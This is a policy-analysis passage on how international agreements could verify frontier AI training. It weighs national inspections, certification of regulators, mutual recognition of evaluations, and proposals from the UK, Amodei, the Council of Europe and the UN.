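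In Hangzhou, the Chinese authority would first explain the extra power use. If the other parties doubted the explanation, inspectors could count the chips, examine the cooling system and choose a few machine halls to enter, while the company's engineers kept code and weights off the screens. The inspectors could also ask the company to rerun part of the declared work and show them only the result. These checks would help them judge whether the explanation was plausible without revealing how the company trains its models.

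The arrangement depends on national authorities, which may be slow, weak or dishonest. It also needs states that will act on the findings. When Syria used chemical weapons while a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the other parties suspended some of its rights, a mild penalty compared with the offence.

Under a similar AI agreement, the AI Office would be the natural authority for the EU's own declarations. It could add little about training in China or the United States, except through companies that sell in Europe. Those companies' Model Reports could be valuable because they would give the EU some information that had not passed through the host state. If a report described a training run missing from China's declaration, the other parties would have a reason to request an inspection. However, Article 78 does not mention international organisations, so the agreement itself would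 have to provide a legal basis for sharing the report.

### Jurisdictional certification

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries' regulation instead of inspecting companies. The organization would check whether each country had written minimum standards into law and could reliably enforce them.

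The closest model is aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits each country's system for overseeing airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ban an airline, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if their government's oversight falls short of international standards. Shipping works similarly, with ports detaining or turning away ships from countries that fail to meet international shipping standards.

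The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, puts countries with weak systems on a "grey" or "black" list. Its auditors examine each country's laws, then judge how well they work against 11 defined outcomes. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) observes that such organisations check whether countries have adopted good rules, but only sometimes whether they enforce them. Because a government can pass a law without enforcing it, an AI body would have to check enforcement as well.

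Trager and colleagues suggest that every certified country should license three things:

- frontier models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk
- companies that train models above a certain amount of compute
- data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers

In the Hangzhou case, the auditors would question the Chinese regulator rather than enter the data centre. They would ask whether it had noticed the extra power use, how it had responded and whether it had enough staff to investigate. If the regulator had ignored the problem, China could lose its certificate. Other members would then ban imports of products whose supply chains involved Chinese AI, and might stop exporting chips to China.

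Trager and colleagues describe a stronger option, in which a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to earn a certificate. Governments usually have to act to punish a violator, and each has a reason to leave that to the others. If the restrictions were already law, a government would have to act to avoid imposing them. However, such an agreement would need more political will at the start, and it could unravel if a major market left, because the other countries would lose both trade with that market and much of the pressure to stay.

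The proposal would appeal to host states because their regulators would keep the algorithms and weights at home, and each country could choose how to meet the standards. A small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies instead of building an expensive agency. But Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared inspections to the certificate in a lift, which people would trust less if the building's owner had signed it. This is a serious objection to certifying any state that may be hiding its own programme.

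Trade restrictions would also be harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. Airport officials know which country an arriving plane comes from, but customs officers cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. If the United States lost its certificate, a ban on everything that involved American AI would cover a large part of world trade, so importing countries would be tempted to certify the United States whatever the auditors found.

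The AI Office would be one of the regulators under audit. It would probably score well on legal powers and less well on results, since it hasn't yet announced a model evaluation. Auditors could judge much of its work from published rules, staff numbers and statistics, but they would need a new legal basis to read its confidential files.

Certification could start small. Ansari describes a suggestion to coordinate compute oversight through peer review, as the Financial Action Task Force does, without a formal treaty. The states could begin by requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are. These checks would help governments find private developers, but a government with its own chips would not appear in any cloud company's records.

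### Mutual recognition

Regulators can also cooperate without a central inspectorate by accepting one another's tests. China's aviation law, for example, recognises a foreign pilot's licence if the issuing country's requirements meet the international minimum. In electrical engineering, testing bodies review one another's work, and members of their system may not demand that a company repeat a test done elsewhere.

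*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes extending to AI the networks that accredit testing and certification bodies in other industries. A recognised certificate would spare companies duplicate tests and make it easier to sell abroad, and governments could favour certified systems when they buy AI. These benefits give companies a commercial reason to take part, so the arrangement could spread without a treaty.

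For the most advanced models, the closest thing to such a network is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Christoph reports that they are developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation. If this work succeeds, the British institute could test a model for cyber risks and the AI Office could rely on the results.

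Accepting one another's tests saves scarce experts but removes some independent checks. Suppose an evaluation has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If five regulators test the model independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.2^5 = 0.032 per cent

or about 1 in 3,000. If four of them accept the first regulator's result, the chance remains 20 per cent. Real tests are less independent than this, because evaluators use similar methods, but it would still be sensible for regulators to repeat the most important tests.

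The members would also have to agree on which models to test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all the jurisdictions it examined address the same four functions in similar terms, but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 use a written description or the type of content the AI produces. Only the EU and South Korea define it by a property of the model and add a numerical threshold. A model could therefore need an evaluation in the EU but fall outside the rules of the partner that was supposed to supply that evaluation.

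EU law already allows some mutual recognition. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, foreign assessment bodies may certify high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the Act's requirements. Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, has no such clause. The AI Office could consider a foreign evaluation as evidence but would still have to reach its own decision. It could have difficulty sharing its own confidential results with the British institute, because Article 78 refers to foreign regulatory authorities and the institute has no regulatory powers.

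A network of this kind would probably miss the second run in Hangzhou. One of its members might test the declared model and find that it matched the developer's report, but nobody would be responsible for reading the electricity meter. Mutual recognition could supply a verification body with good tests but could not replace it.

### What the host states would have to accept

Under the two-level arrangement, the United States and China would have to admit inspectors from countries they distrust and let other governments read at least some of the findings, even when an inspection was inconvenient. The United States has a mixed record with chemical weapons inspections. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepts routine inspections, but its implementing law lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security and prevents inspectors from sending samples to foreign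 laboratories. If both countries passed similar laws for AI, a right to request challenge inspections would have little practical effect.

According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. The convention still has no inspectors, and it did not detect a large secret Soviet programme that defectors later exposed.

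Host states might worry less about leaks if they trusted the staff. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to use information from national intelligence services. Trager and colleagues describe how the agency limited that information to a few employees, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. Governments could also brief the director general in private. These measures encouraged states to give the IAEA information, but an AI verification body would have to persuade states to let its inspectors collect information themselves.

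Reserving seats on the body's board for the leading AI states could also help, because it would give the United States and China some protection against politically motivated inspections. The other members would need enough votes to prevent the two from protecting each other. The IAEA similarly reserves 13 of its board's 35 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology.

### The American and Chinese positions

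In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. The administration stresses sovereignty and competition, particularly the fear that foreign bureaucracies would slow American companies and help China catch up.

China speaks more favourably of international institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. But he emphasised cooperation and wider access to the technology. An organisation could help poorer countries use AI without inspecting any Chinese data centre, so the proposal is weak evidence of whether China would accept verification.

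The two governments have an official dialogue on AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using it to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress and to prepare verification measures. It also wants national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity for verification together. IFP sees this as a way for both governments to move faster if they later want an agreement, without committing to one now.

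*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a stricter agreement that would put the two rivals in charge from the start. Its members would track AI chips to verify the limits on training. This arrangement would avoid having to persuade the rivals to join an institution that others had designed, but they would have to give up much more than under the imagined agreement.

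### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to start with principles. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the country as an "honest broker" for a global agreement on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The proposal became more specific on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027:

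- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham argues that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Britain is offering other countries the institute's expertise.

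The points about incidents and independent experts overlap with what the EU already requires, so the AI Office's forms and access rules could help make those points more precise. The announcement calls for transparency from companies and offers them help with independent evaluations. It does not propose an international inspectorate, and it resembles mutual recognition more than a system for checking states.

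An advantage of the G20 is that the EU, the United States and China are all members. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to seek global guardrails but describes both American and Chinese participation as necessary. G20 agreements are political commitments, so even a successful compact would need a treaty or national laws to give it legal force.

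Britain does not yet have a dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. This may make Britain more acceptable to Washington as a broker. It would also make it difficult for Britain to be certified under the system that Trager and colleagues propose, because auditors would find a skilled testing institute but no regulator that could compel developers to cooperate.

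### Amodei's plan for testing and pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed much more intrusive supervision. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. He set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November.

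*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing of the most advanced development. Dario Amodei would let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

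Embedded evaluators would be very useful to a national authority under a two-level agreement because they would be much more likely than an annual visitor to notice a second training run. But Chinese officials would have little reason to trust American evaluators at Anthropic, and the same would be true of American officials and Chinese evaluators in Hangzhou, so international inspectors would still have to check some of the evaluators' work.

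The imagined agreement's waiting period would be harder to verify than its reporting rule. A company could finish training a model in June and tell inspectors that its staff would not start using it for research until September. Inspectors would have to find out what the staff were doing with the model in July, which an electricity meter could not show.

Supporters of pacing see common rules as a way out of a race that no company can safely leave on its own. Amodei also argues that the risks depend heavily on how developers build and test their models, which is a reason to check those choices before release. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay.

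Opponents question the motives behind the plan. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November version "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. A slowdown could protect the leading company, which is a good reason to keep developers from writing the rules or choosing the inspectors, but it does not show that outside testing is a bad idea.

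### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, already has a binding treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024 and requires parties to make sure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside the Council can also join its treaties.

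The treaty would need major additions before it could support verification. *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a December 2025 brief by Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute, notes that each party decides whether and how to apply the obligations to private companies, that national security uses are exempt, and that the treaty has no clear mechanism for checking compliance. A conference of the parties could adopt further protocols once the treaty is in force, so one on training runs is possible in principle.

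The treaty negotiations help show how far the EU can export its approach. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, found that the Commission and the United States dominated them. The Commission delayed serious talks until it had a mandate from the member states, and wanted a treaty that would fit the AI Act, which the EU had not yet passed. American negotiators wanted the treaty to cover only public uses of AI, partly because Congress had not decided how to regulate companies. Civil society groups warned that weak obligations would reduce the treaty to a declaration of principles.

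The EU accepted a looser text for the Council of Europe's AI treaty to attract more countries, since its own companies would have to follow the AI Act anyway. The United States signed the treaty under President Biden but has not ratified it, and GPPi considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. China could not take part in the negotiations because it is neither a member nor an observer of the Council of Europe. The treaty might still help like-minded countries set up compatible regulators, but a verification agreement would need a forum that includes both host states, the United States and China.

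The UN includes both, along with the countries that import AI and would bear some of the risks, and September's call for control of frontier models was addressed to its members. Trager and colleagues caution that the permanent members of the Security Council agree less about AI than they did about nuclear weapons, which all five wanted to stop others from acquiring. They suggest that a smaller group could start the organisation and admit others later, and that it could even begin without a treaty, as the body that manages the internet's domain names did. Without a treaty, the organisation could certify regulators and develop tests, but its inspectors would need at least the host state's consent to enter the data centre in Hangzhou.
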